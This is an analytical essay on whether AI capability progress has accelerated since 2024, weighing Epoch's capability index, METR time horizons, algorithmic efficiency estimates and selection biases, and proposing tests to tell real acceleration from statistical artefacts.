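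He then ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation between ln D and ε, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate to 45% a year, about half the rate that study found. The regression estimated the rate at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The formula gives the same numbers if data grew by about 0.95 a year in log terms and C was V/4 in the first case and −V/4 in the second.

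These numbers depend on how much the laboratories' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously. He also offers some evidence that progress is overstated. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year / β, the lower value could overstate it about ninefold. He calls this a first pass because many other things could explain the gap. Ho and colleagues attributed it to the scale of the models in their data.

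A ninefold overstatement of the growth rate seems unlikely. The 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold in ten years. If the true growth rate were a ninth of the study's estimate, the ten-year gain would be only threefold, less than the Transformer alone delivered in translation. But smaller biases in either direction are quite plausible.

By itself, this bias changes the estimated rate of progress but doesn't make it appear to rise. If something else changes over time, the bias can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose g stays at 0.45 and C is minus a quarter of V. If the growth of data, s, increases from 0.5 to 1.0 a year, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress rises from 77% to 93%, even though algorithms improve no faster than before. With a positive C of the same size, the estimate would fall from 26% to 16%.

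### Gains that depend on scale

Whitfill recommends experiments that vary the algorithms or the compute directly. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They used small-scale tests and published results to estimate the gain from known improvements. It was less than a hundredfold, at least 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain from the 2024 study.

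Most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured this growth and extrapolated it to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 compute budget.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a log scale |
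|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The better balance came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla project, which trained a smaller model on more text. The total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but over ten years that is only the difference between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold growth a year. The estimate of 352 depends on an extrapolation from smaller experiments, so the agreement may be partly luck.

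Sherry and Thompson found the same effect of problem size in textbook algorithms. Suppose a new design's advantage grows as the 0.2 power of compute. If compute rises fivefold a year, measured efficiency rises 38% a year without any new invention. If compute doubled only every 21 months, as it did before 2010, the gain would be 8% a year. A jump in spending can therefore be mistaken for faster algorithmic progress.

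The gain is real for whoever trains the large model, but a developer whose budget never grows gets much less of it, so no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to everyone.

### Why the latest estimates are so high

A different method gives a much higher estimate of the rate of progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues placed models on a common scale of capability, which also underlies the ECI. As one check, they looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute than any previous model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The team had few data points and considered this method quite unreliable.

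Comparing models with similar amounts of training compute also gives a wide range of estimates for yearly capability gains, from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4.

An informal estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, is higher still, at 16- to 60-fold a year. This estimate is for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing result.

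| Estimate | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers that match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements at 2023 scale | 2.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models that match earlier capabilities | median 10×, range 2–400× |
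| MIRI | Catch-up to earlier capabilities | 16–60× |

The rows are roughly in order of publication, so algorithmic progress seems to speed up sharply in the last two. But these rows use tests of capability, which include gains from training after the initial stage, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Loss on ordinary text misses many of those gains. Unlike the first model to reach a new level of capability, a model that catches up can also learn from a stronger model's outputs, and the stronger model's compute isn't counted in the total for the model that catches up.

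Selection also raises the catch-up figures. The frontier series keeps only models that set a record for low compute, which favors models with lucky test scores or underestimated compute. Short intervals then magnify any error. If a model appeared to need a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the yearly gain would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, an absurd result that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* itself warns about. Over two years, the same fivefold error would add a factor of only 2.2 a year.

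Some of the increase may still be real, because the catch-up estimates focus on more recent models. The table can't show how much, since no row applies one method to both an early and a late period.

### One rate per period

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI systems may take over much of the work of improving algorithms relatively early, which could make progress even faster. But the estimates so far are poorly suited to detecting such an acceleration.

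Hernandez and Brown's headline figure is an average over seven years. The formula in the 2024 study assumes a constant rate, so it would give a single rate even if progress had sped up halfway through. Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown suggests that progress was far from constant, since one design change, the switch to Transformers, accounted for most of the gain. A period that includes that switch will show much faster progress than one that starts just after it, whether or not researchers became more productive.

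Each catch-up comparison has its own date, so together they could in principle reveal a change, but the yearly gains vary enormously, from 2-fold to 400-fold. A rough guess from that range is that their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.3. If so, a test at the 5% level with 11 independent comparisons in each of two periods would detect a rise from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, which doubles the growth rate, only about half the time.

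## AI capability scores since 2022

Compute and algorithms are inputs to AI progress. Two widely used indices are meant to measure the result by testing what finished models can do. They are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the time horizon, from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both have grown faster since 2024 than before.

### What a point and a minute mean

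No single test can compare AI models from different years, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. The ECI links many tests together. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (a) together, using scores from models that took overlapping sets of tests. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can therefore keep rising in a straight line while scores on an individual benchmark level off.

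Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), because the formula does not determine the size of a point. One point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models.

METR measures AI capability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

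Acceleration means a shorter doubling time for the time horizon and more points per year for the ECI. The two scales match closely. The ECI rose by 3.8 points per doubling of the horizon between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour), and by 3.7 points per doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours). One ECI point therefore corresponds to a horizon about 20% longer.

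### Faster growth from 2024

Epoch AI first reported an acceleration using 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and fitted their scores with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the breakpoint, April 8, 2024 fit best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

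| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two-part trend fit the data better than a single line on the Bayesian information criterion (47.0 versus 50.4, where lower is better), and did so in about 80% of the random samples Epoch drew from its data. The bend also passes a test that allows for the search over possible dates, since the fit implies an F statistic of about 10, above the threshold of about 6.4 for trend lines that join. But there are only 17 records, and their errors are probably not independent.

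METR's figures support the same conclusion. Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision of METR's tasks and estimates, gives a shorter doubling time the later the fit starts.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The correction hardly affects the trend. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons doubled nearly eight times from the start of 2024 to late 2025. Lowering the final estimate by 20% would remove only a third of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

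The choice of tasks affects the measured trend more. On the earlier version of METR's test, the time horizon was 8.6 minutes for the GPT-4 model of November 2023 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two years later. On version 1.1, the horizons are about 4 minutes and 320 minutes. The change of version raised the measured gain between the two models from 34-fold to about 80-fold and shortened the doubling time from 147 days to about 120. Using the older version, Epoch found that growth in the horizon sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024.

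### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more demanding test. It compares curves by how well they predict results for models not used to fit them. Besides the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, it uses two other measures. One is a mathematics index that combines results from competition problems, the research-level FrontierMath benchmark and other tests. The other comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

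Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Changes with the type of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
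| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

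Epoch also selected the data in four ways. The first kept every model that set a record when it came out. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third used the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records. The fourth also used one value per day, but took it from a straight line drawn between each record and the next.

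For each combination, Epoch fitted the curves to the early data only, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months, because shorter forecasts are a weak test and longer ones leave too few data. It then checked whether dropping a single release, or a tenth of the daily values, would change which curve ranked first.

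Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. This conclusion held for all four ways of selecting models. But several other accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact form of the acceleration is uncertain. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best.

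The forecasts also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models in early 2024, because none had been released. Epoch included one in 2026 because reasoning models had by then turned out to matter. It also admits that the category is imprecise, since laboratories began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) within the same few months.

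### How well selection explains the bend

More frequent releases could make progress look faster. Of Epoch's 17 record scores, six came in the 28 months before the break and eleven in the 19 months after it. Drawing the best score as flat between releases makes a period with few releases look like stagnation, so Epoch also joined the records with sloping lines. The break was still there, and it also appeared among the main numbered releases alone, without the many minor variants that companies now produce.

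Having more competing models also raises the expected record score, but only modestly. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, increasing the number of models from 20 to 80 would raise the expected record by about 1.7 points, a one-time gain. Between April 2024 and the end of 2025, the faster trend added about 12 points more than the earlier pace would have.

The choice of subjects is a stronger reason for doubt. Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and laboratories have targeted them. The measures also overlap, because FrontierMath contributes to both the mathematics index and the ECI. The three are therefore not independent evidence of a general speedup.

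WeirdML V2 fits this explanation because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration. The acceleration in mathematics and programming may be real, but it is unclear how far it extends to work that is harder to check.

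Data on models from before 2023 are sparse, and Epoch normally leaves these models out of the ECI. To include them, it accepted models with only three benchmark scores, although every record holder had at least four. GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 has an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch found that leaving out the older models did not change its conclusions much, and its later analyses rely mainly or entirely on data from 2023 onwards.

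But that makes the year after GPT-4 much more important. The next table uses the scores from Epoch's first analysis.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 (GLaM) to March 2023 (GPT-4) | 109.0 | 125.8 | 13.4 |
| March 2023 to Feb 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 125.8 | 126.6 | 0.8 |
| Feb 2024 to Nov 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 126.6 | 154.0 | 15.9 |

By these numbers, progress was fast, stopped for a year and then became fast again. Much of the slowness in the "before" period would then come from a long pause after one exceptional model. However, the dates in this table were easy to pick with hindsight, and the first rate is very uncertain because GLaM's true score could be anywhere from 89 to 116.

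METR's longer record is better evidence that progress sped up in 2024 rather than just resuming after a pause. Excluding the pause, the time horizon doubled every six or seven months between GPT-2 in 2019, when it was about 2 seconds, and GPT-4 in 2023, when it was 4 minutes. It doubled about every three months from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

The choice of start dates can exaggerate this contrast. METR's fit from 2024 begins at the end of the pause, which tends to make the line steeper. Epoch's breakpoint search and its forecasts reduce the problem because neither requires choosing a start date for the faster trend in advance.

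The break falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, partly because Epoch AI required its two lines to meet. Epoch's September 2026 analysis fits reasoning models separately, and they start almost 5 points above the other models' trend. Lines that must meet cannot jump to that higher level, so they have to bend earlier to reach it. If extended backwards, the two separate lines cross in February 2024.

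Reasoning models probably don't account for all of the speedup, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. The September analysis gives non-reasoning models an average gain of 6 points a year, but they gained only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5's release in February 2025.

The scales are also arbitrary. Stretching the lower part of the ECI enough would remove the bend. It would also straighten METR's trend, because the ECI is nearly proportional to the logarithm of METR's horizon. Their agreement shows that the ECI's statistics did not create the bend, but not that a point on either scale always represents the same gain in capability. WeirdML V2 eases this concern a little, because Epoch built an index for it with almost the same statistical model as the mathematics index and got a straight line.

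### Benchmarks built around current models

The ECI and the time horizon could also agree because they share a flaw. People design benchmarks to be useful for the models of the day, so they usually choose questions those models get wrong.

Suppose an author writes 1,000 questions. The best current model always answers 400 correctly, always fails another 400, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. The author tests the model once and keeps only the 500 questions it got wrong, including 100 it missed by chance. The model's score on the new benchmark is 0%. A new model with exactly the same ability gets half of those 100 right and scores 10%.

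If a benchmark's author keeps only questions that an existing model gets wrong, a later model that is no better can still score higher, and the index records this as progress. A steady supply of such benchmarks would inflate the index's growth at a constant rate. Progress would appear to speed up only if filtering became more common or more severe, for example if authors began to screen questions against the best models around 2024. The problem libraries used in research on optimization solvers have a similar bias.

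METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. But METR still has to choose tasks that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and its January 2026 revision considerably changed the measured gain between two existing models.

One proposed check is to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Nobody could have filtered a benchmark's questions using a model that didn't exist yet, so every model would be in the same position as the later one in the example. If the bend disappeared, filtering would be the likely cause; otherwise, the bend would need another explanation. Neither Epoch's first analysis nor its April test includes this check.

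The check can also be biased in the opposite direction, because laboratories can train on published benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. Developers of a model released three years after a benchmark have had more opportunity to do this than developers of one released after three months. A fairer check would use only benchmarks published, say, six to eighteen months before each model, but this would leave few tests for the earliest models, for which there is already little data.

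### Records after December 2025

Epoch's first analysis ended in December 2025, so later models' scores can be used to test it. Refitting its 17 records reproduces its published slopes and goodness of fit, and extending the refitted trend gives a forecast for any later date. The table compares this forecast with one from the best single straight line through the same records, which rises 10.9 points a year.

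| New record | Date (2026) | ECI | Two-part trend | Single line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 158.6 | 158.9 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 |

The two-part trend was off by less than a point on average, and the single line by almost 5. If the pace from before April 2024 had continued, the record would have reached only about 147 by June. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Epoch has since recalculated its scores. For example, it now gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 instead of 154.0. But revisions of that size are too small to explain the single line's error.

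Epoch's September data run to mid-August and show no further record. By then, the existing record was about 3 points below the two-part trend. Gaps like this are normal between releases. Just before o1 appeared in December 2024, the record was nearly 4 points below the trend.

The new records up to June 2026 stayed close to the faster trend line. This is an out-of-sample success for that trend, though on the same index, with the same emphasis on mathematics and programming. It also counts against continued acceleration, which should have moved the records above the line. In its September analysis, Epoch likewise describes the record among reasoning models as rising in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

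METR's horizons are less useful for this test because its tasks are too short to measure the newest models precisely. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the interval in the older version ran from 1.8 to 20 hours, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

### A further rise at Anthropic

People began to suspect that progress had sped up again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether extra training compute could explain the model's jump in ability. Mythos Preview appeared to belong to a new class of larger models, and if Anthropic had exceeded its compute trend for only this model, progress might slow again with later ones. The essay also warns that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own version of the ECI compared with Epoch's.

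Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at Anthropic's revenue as another indicator. It tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which would amount to 81-fold growth if the pace lasted a year, though Todd thought that unlikely. He also doubted that AI assistance had made researchers productive enough to explain Mythos. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one considered Mythos a replacement for an entry-level research scientist.

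Better evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute data and about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

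The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's estimate that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, an estimate Infobae describes as very uncertain.

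Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and faster work by individuals does not speed up the company as much, since experiments still need time and chips.

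Epoch's public scores show a similar speedup for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the calculation ends in mid-August instead, because Epoch's table lists no better Anthropic model by then.

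Part of this gain came from catching up. Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 but held the record by June 2026. The record across all companies rose by only 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. One company's progress can therefore speed up while the record keeps rising at the same rate. Language models similarly caught up with the largest AI systems in training compute.

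METR's estimate also includes newer models than the public scores do. A calculation in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Thezvi thinks the added models matter because, with the public models alone, readers could still see one jump at Mythos and no change of pace before or after it.

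Adding unreleased models can itself create a selection effect. Suppose Anthropic's models improve by 13 points a year and come out three months after training ends. If a chart dates the old models by release and the newest by the end of training, a year's improvement appears to take only nine months. The measured rate rises to 17.3 points a year, 1.33 times the true rate. This would matter only if METR mixed the two kinds of date, and the effect is too small to explain a factor of 1.9 alone.

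METR gave two more reasons to doubt its estimate. AECI measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain in general research ability. The rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within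 weeks.

METR saw no major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

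The public data so far are consistent with a single speedup in 2024. METR's assessment is evidence of a second, which public releases have not yet confirmed. If Anthropic's best ECI score grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate of 12.9 points a year, the record score would rise from 162.5 in June 2026 to about 176 at the start of 2027. Epoch's straight-line forecast for that date is 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

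## Data and tests that would tell acceleration from selection

Each selection effect leaves a different pattern in a record, so no single data set can rule out all of them. The table lists the main effects.

| Selection effect | Pattern it leaves | Data that would expose it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias in lists | Entries crowd towards the date of the list | Lists compiled at different past dates | Modis's and Panov's milestones |
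| Survivorship bias | Progress looks too fast, and the trend bends if failures vanish unevenly over time | Complete registers that include failures | Histories of successful products |
| Short follow-up | The newest entries all spread quickly | All products launched in a given year, followed for equally long | Kurzweil's adoption times |
| More entrants | Records rise but the typical entrant does not improve | Whole distributions, with the number of entrants | Chatbot Arena |
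| Tests built around current systems | A burst of progress near the date of the test | Fixed tests, run on old and new systems | Problem libraries for solvers |
| Metric switching | Each new measure grows faster than the last | Measures named before the results are known | Clock speed, transistor counts, AI chip speeds |
| Searching for a break | A bend at whatever date fits best | A break date from outside information, then new data | Records of computing cost |
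| Secrecy | Gaps among the newest systems | Evidence that developers do not control, such as chip sales | AI training compute |

### Lists compiled at different dates

A real surge of inventions should appear at the same dates in every list, whereas one caused by recency bias should shift to later dates in newer lists. Histories of technology written around 1900, 1950 and 2000 would be enough for a first test. Modis's update of his list provides only a limited test because he compiled both versions.

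Acceleration and selection are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same pattern in a list of inventions. If people invent at a constant rate but lists lose half of their older inventions every 50 years, the number of listed inventions per year doubles every 50 years. The same pattern appears if lists lose nothing and the rate of invention doubles every 50 years.

| | Entries from 1900 | Entries from 1950 | Entries from 2000 |
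|---|---|---|---|
| Constant invention, list of 1950 | 50 | 100 | |
| Constant invention, list of 2000 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Doubling invention, list of 1950 | 50 | 100 | |
| Doubling invention, list of 2000 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Forgetting and real growth both produce lists with half as many entries from 1900 as from 1950, so that ratio cannot distinguish them. Comparing raw counts in an earlier and a later list can. If the earlier list has 50 entries from 1900, the later one will have 25 if inventions are being forgotten, but still 50 if the growth is real. This works only if both compilers applied the same standard. In a book of fixed length, the author has to cut old entries to make room for new ones, even if nobody has forgotten them. A researcher would therefore need to track named inventions from one book to the next and find out why any were dropped.

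The raw material exists in old encyclopedias, textbooks and exhibition catalogues, but there is no version with consistent dates and categories. If two people each spent ten minutes checking every entry in thirty books with 300 entries each, the task would take 3,000 hours, or a little under two years of one person's work.

Economists have already built archives of this kind for official statistics. Governments keep revising their figures for past output and employment, so today's figures differ from those people saw at the time. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of dated snapshots, or vintages, of US data, one for each quarter since November 1965. The August 1968 vintage contains only the data a forecaster could have looked up on the fifteenth of that month.

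The vintages show how a revision can remove an acceleration. In the 1995 vintage, growth in US business investment jumped from 1.0% a year in the late 1980s to 5.7% in the early 1990s. In the 1999 vintage, it rose from 1.1% to 2.7%, so about two-thirds of the speedup disappeared. Growth in consumer spending on durable goods rose slightly in the 1995 vintage, from 4.7% to 4.9%, but fell from 5.0% to 3.2% in the 1999 vintage. Croushore and Stark attribute most of the revision to investment growth to a new way of weighting the index, which especially affected spending on computers. The revisions changed growth in total output much less.

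Reconstructing the old vintages took a lot of work. Data collection had been under way for eight years when the paper came out, and a "small army" of undergraduate interns did most of the typing. Old publications often printed revised figures without the dates when they had become available. Maintaining the archive is easier, and the Philadelphia Fed still updates its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* monthly. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has run a similar archive, ALFRED, since 2006. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives the example of US employment in September 2017, which fell by 33,000 in the first release but rose by as many as 38,000 in later ones.

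AI indices also need to be archived, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. Saving a dated copy of every version takes almost no effort if it starts early.

### Complete registers

A complete register would list every product or technology that entered a field, with its performance each year and the date it left. Patent files include many failures but rarely record how well an invention worked. Cost databases record performance, but mostly for technologies that lasted long enough for someone to collect the data.

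Finance has a good precedent for measuring the effect of selection. Databases that list only the mutual funds still operating make the industry look better than it was. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had closed. The closed funds had earned about 4% a year less than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about one point in samples longer than 15 years.

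The bias grows because funds tend to close after several poor years rather than one. Suppose a fund closes whenever its total return over the past three years is too low. A fund still open at the end of 1995 has passed three tests that include its 1990 return (in 1990, 1991 and 1992), but only one that includes its 1995 return. Survivors' returns are therefore more inflated for 1990 than for 1995. If companies abandon technologies in the same way, a record of the surviving technologies will exaggerate progress most in the older years. This would hide acceleration rather than make it appear where there is none, much like the push of the past in evolutionary trees.

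Mark Carhart built the original fund register for his 1995 dissertation. CRSP, a research center founded at the University of Chicago, continued it using magazines and printed annual volumes. According to the January 2026 release notes (CRSP, 2026), the register has 74,991 entries, one for each class of a fund's shares, and 45,070 of them are no longer active, so a list of current funds would omit 60% of the register.

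Even this register has gaps. Carhart and colleagues could not find exact closing dates for 250 of the 725 closed funds, and for 53 of those they had no returns, often because the funds were too small to appear in print. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* found that missing returns have the same effect as survivorship bias. CRSP also warns that some private funds add their earlier returns when they open to the public, which only successful funds get to do. A register of technologies would have the same problem if companies published prototype data only after a product succeeded.

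Technologies would be harder to register than funds. Returns can be compared across all funds, but batteries and televisions need different units, and both get better as well as cheaper. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to adjust their cost data for changes in quality, but considered the work prohibitive. A realistic start would be to follow one kind of product, such as every battery in the trade catalogues of a few chosen years, for twenty years, whether or not it sold. Following each product for the same length of time would also remove the bias in adoption times.

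### Fixed tests and whole distributions

Reruns of old and new solvers on the same computer show that fixed tests are practical for software. For AI models, they are practical only while someone can still run the old models. Open-weight models stay available, but outsiders cannot run a closed model once its developer withdraws it.

Each test can also track progress for only a limited time. In the ECI formula, a model's score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 rises from 5% to 95% as its capability rises by 59 points. If capability rises 15 points a year, the benchmark gives useful scores for about four years. A test meant to last a decade would need tasks ranging from trivial to far beyond current systems, and its designers could not choose them by checking what current systems get wrong.

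Changing a test partway through makes its trend harder to interpret. The trend was faster on METR's Time Horizon 1.1, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, METR had also added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. Both changes are reasonable, but METR has to run the same models on both versions to measure their effect. Computing time is a small part of the cost of such a test, which also requires timing skilled people on the tasks. If three people attempt each of 500 tasks and the average task takes four hours, the timing takes 6,000 hours. A cheap substitute is to score models only on benchmarks that existed before they did.

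The full distribution of results helps show whether a field has better entrants or just more of them. If a field gains entrants of unchanged quality, the expected record rises but the median stays the same. If the technology improves across the field, both rise.

Some of these data already exist, because Epoch scores many models that never held the record. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its data collection focused on highly cited models, so weak, obscure and unreleased ones are scarce. Adding them would take little work beyond running the benchmarks, since fitting the statistical model usually takes several seconds. The median can mislead, though, because it falls when companies release more small, cheap models, and it won't show a real speedup that only the leading laboratories experience. Following the main releases of the same group of developers would avoid the first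 problem, and comparing the leading laboratories with the rest would reveal such a speedup.

### Measures named in advance

Whether Claude Mythos Preview shows acceleration depends on the index used. Todd reports that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of Epoch's index, but that on Anthropic's own version it represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while the top of Epoch's depends mainly on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's index because he thinks coding matters more for whether AI can speed up its own development. That is a good reason, but he gave it after both results were out, and someone who expected no acceleration could give an equally good reason for preferring Epoch's.

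Naming the measure beforehand requires only a wait for results, but developers can still train for that measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with those on which none had. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a real gap would make progress appear to speed up only if it widened, and the paper did not report how the gap changed over time.

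### A protocol for testing acceleration

A test should start with a null model of steady progress, which can be the random walk with drift for costs and a straight line with errors around it for the ECI. The null model also has to include the selection. A researcher can simulate steady progress, keep only the record-setting models, analyse them exactly like the real ones, and repeat this a thousand times. If more than 50 of the simulated series bend at least as sharply as the real one, the bend is not significant at the 5% level.

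The break date should be chosen using evidence other than the scores. For AI, an obvious choice is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, though even this date benefits from hindsight. In the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter thought it safe to move a fitted breakpoint later, to around mid-2024, if that better fit prior beliefs. This does little harm when describing a trend, but in a test it lets the analyst's expectations shape the result.

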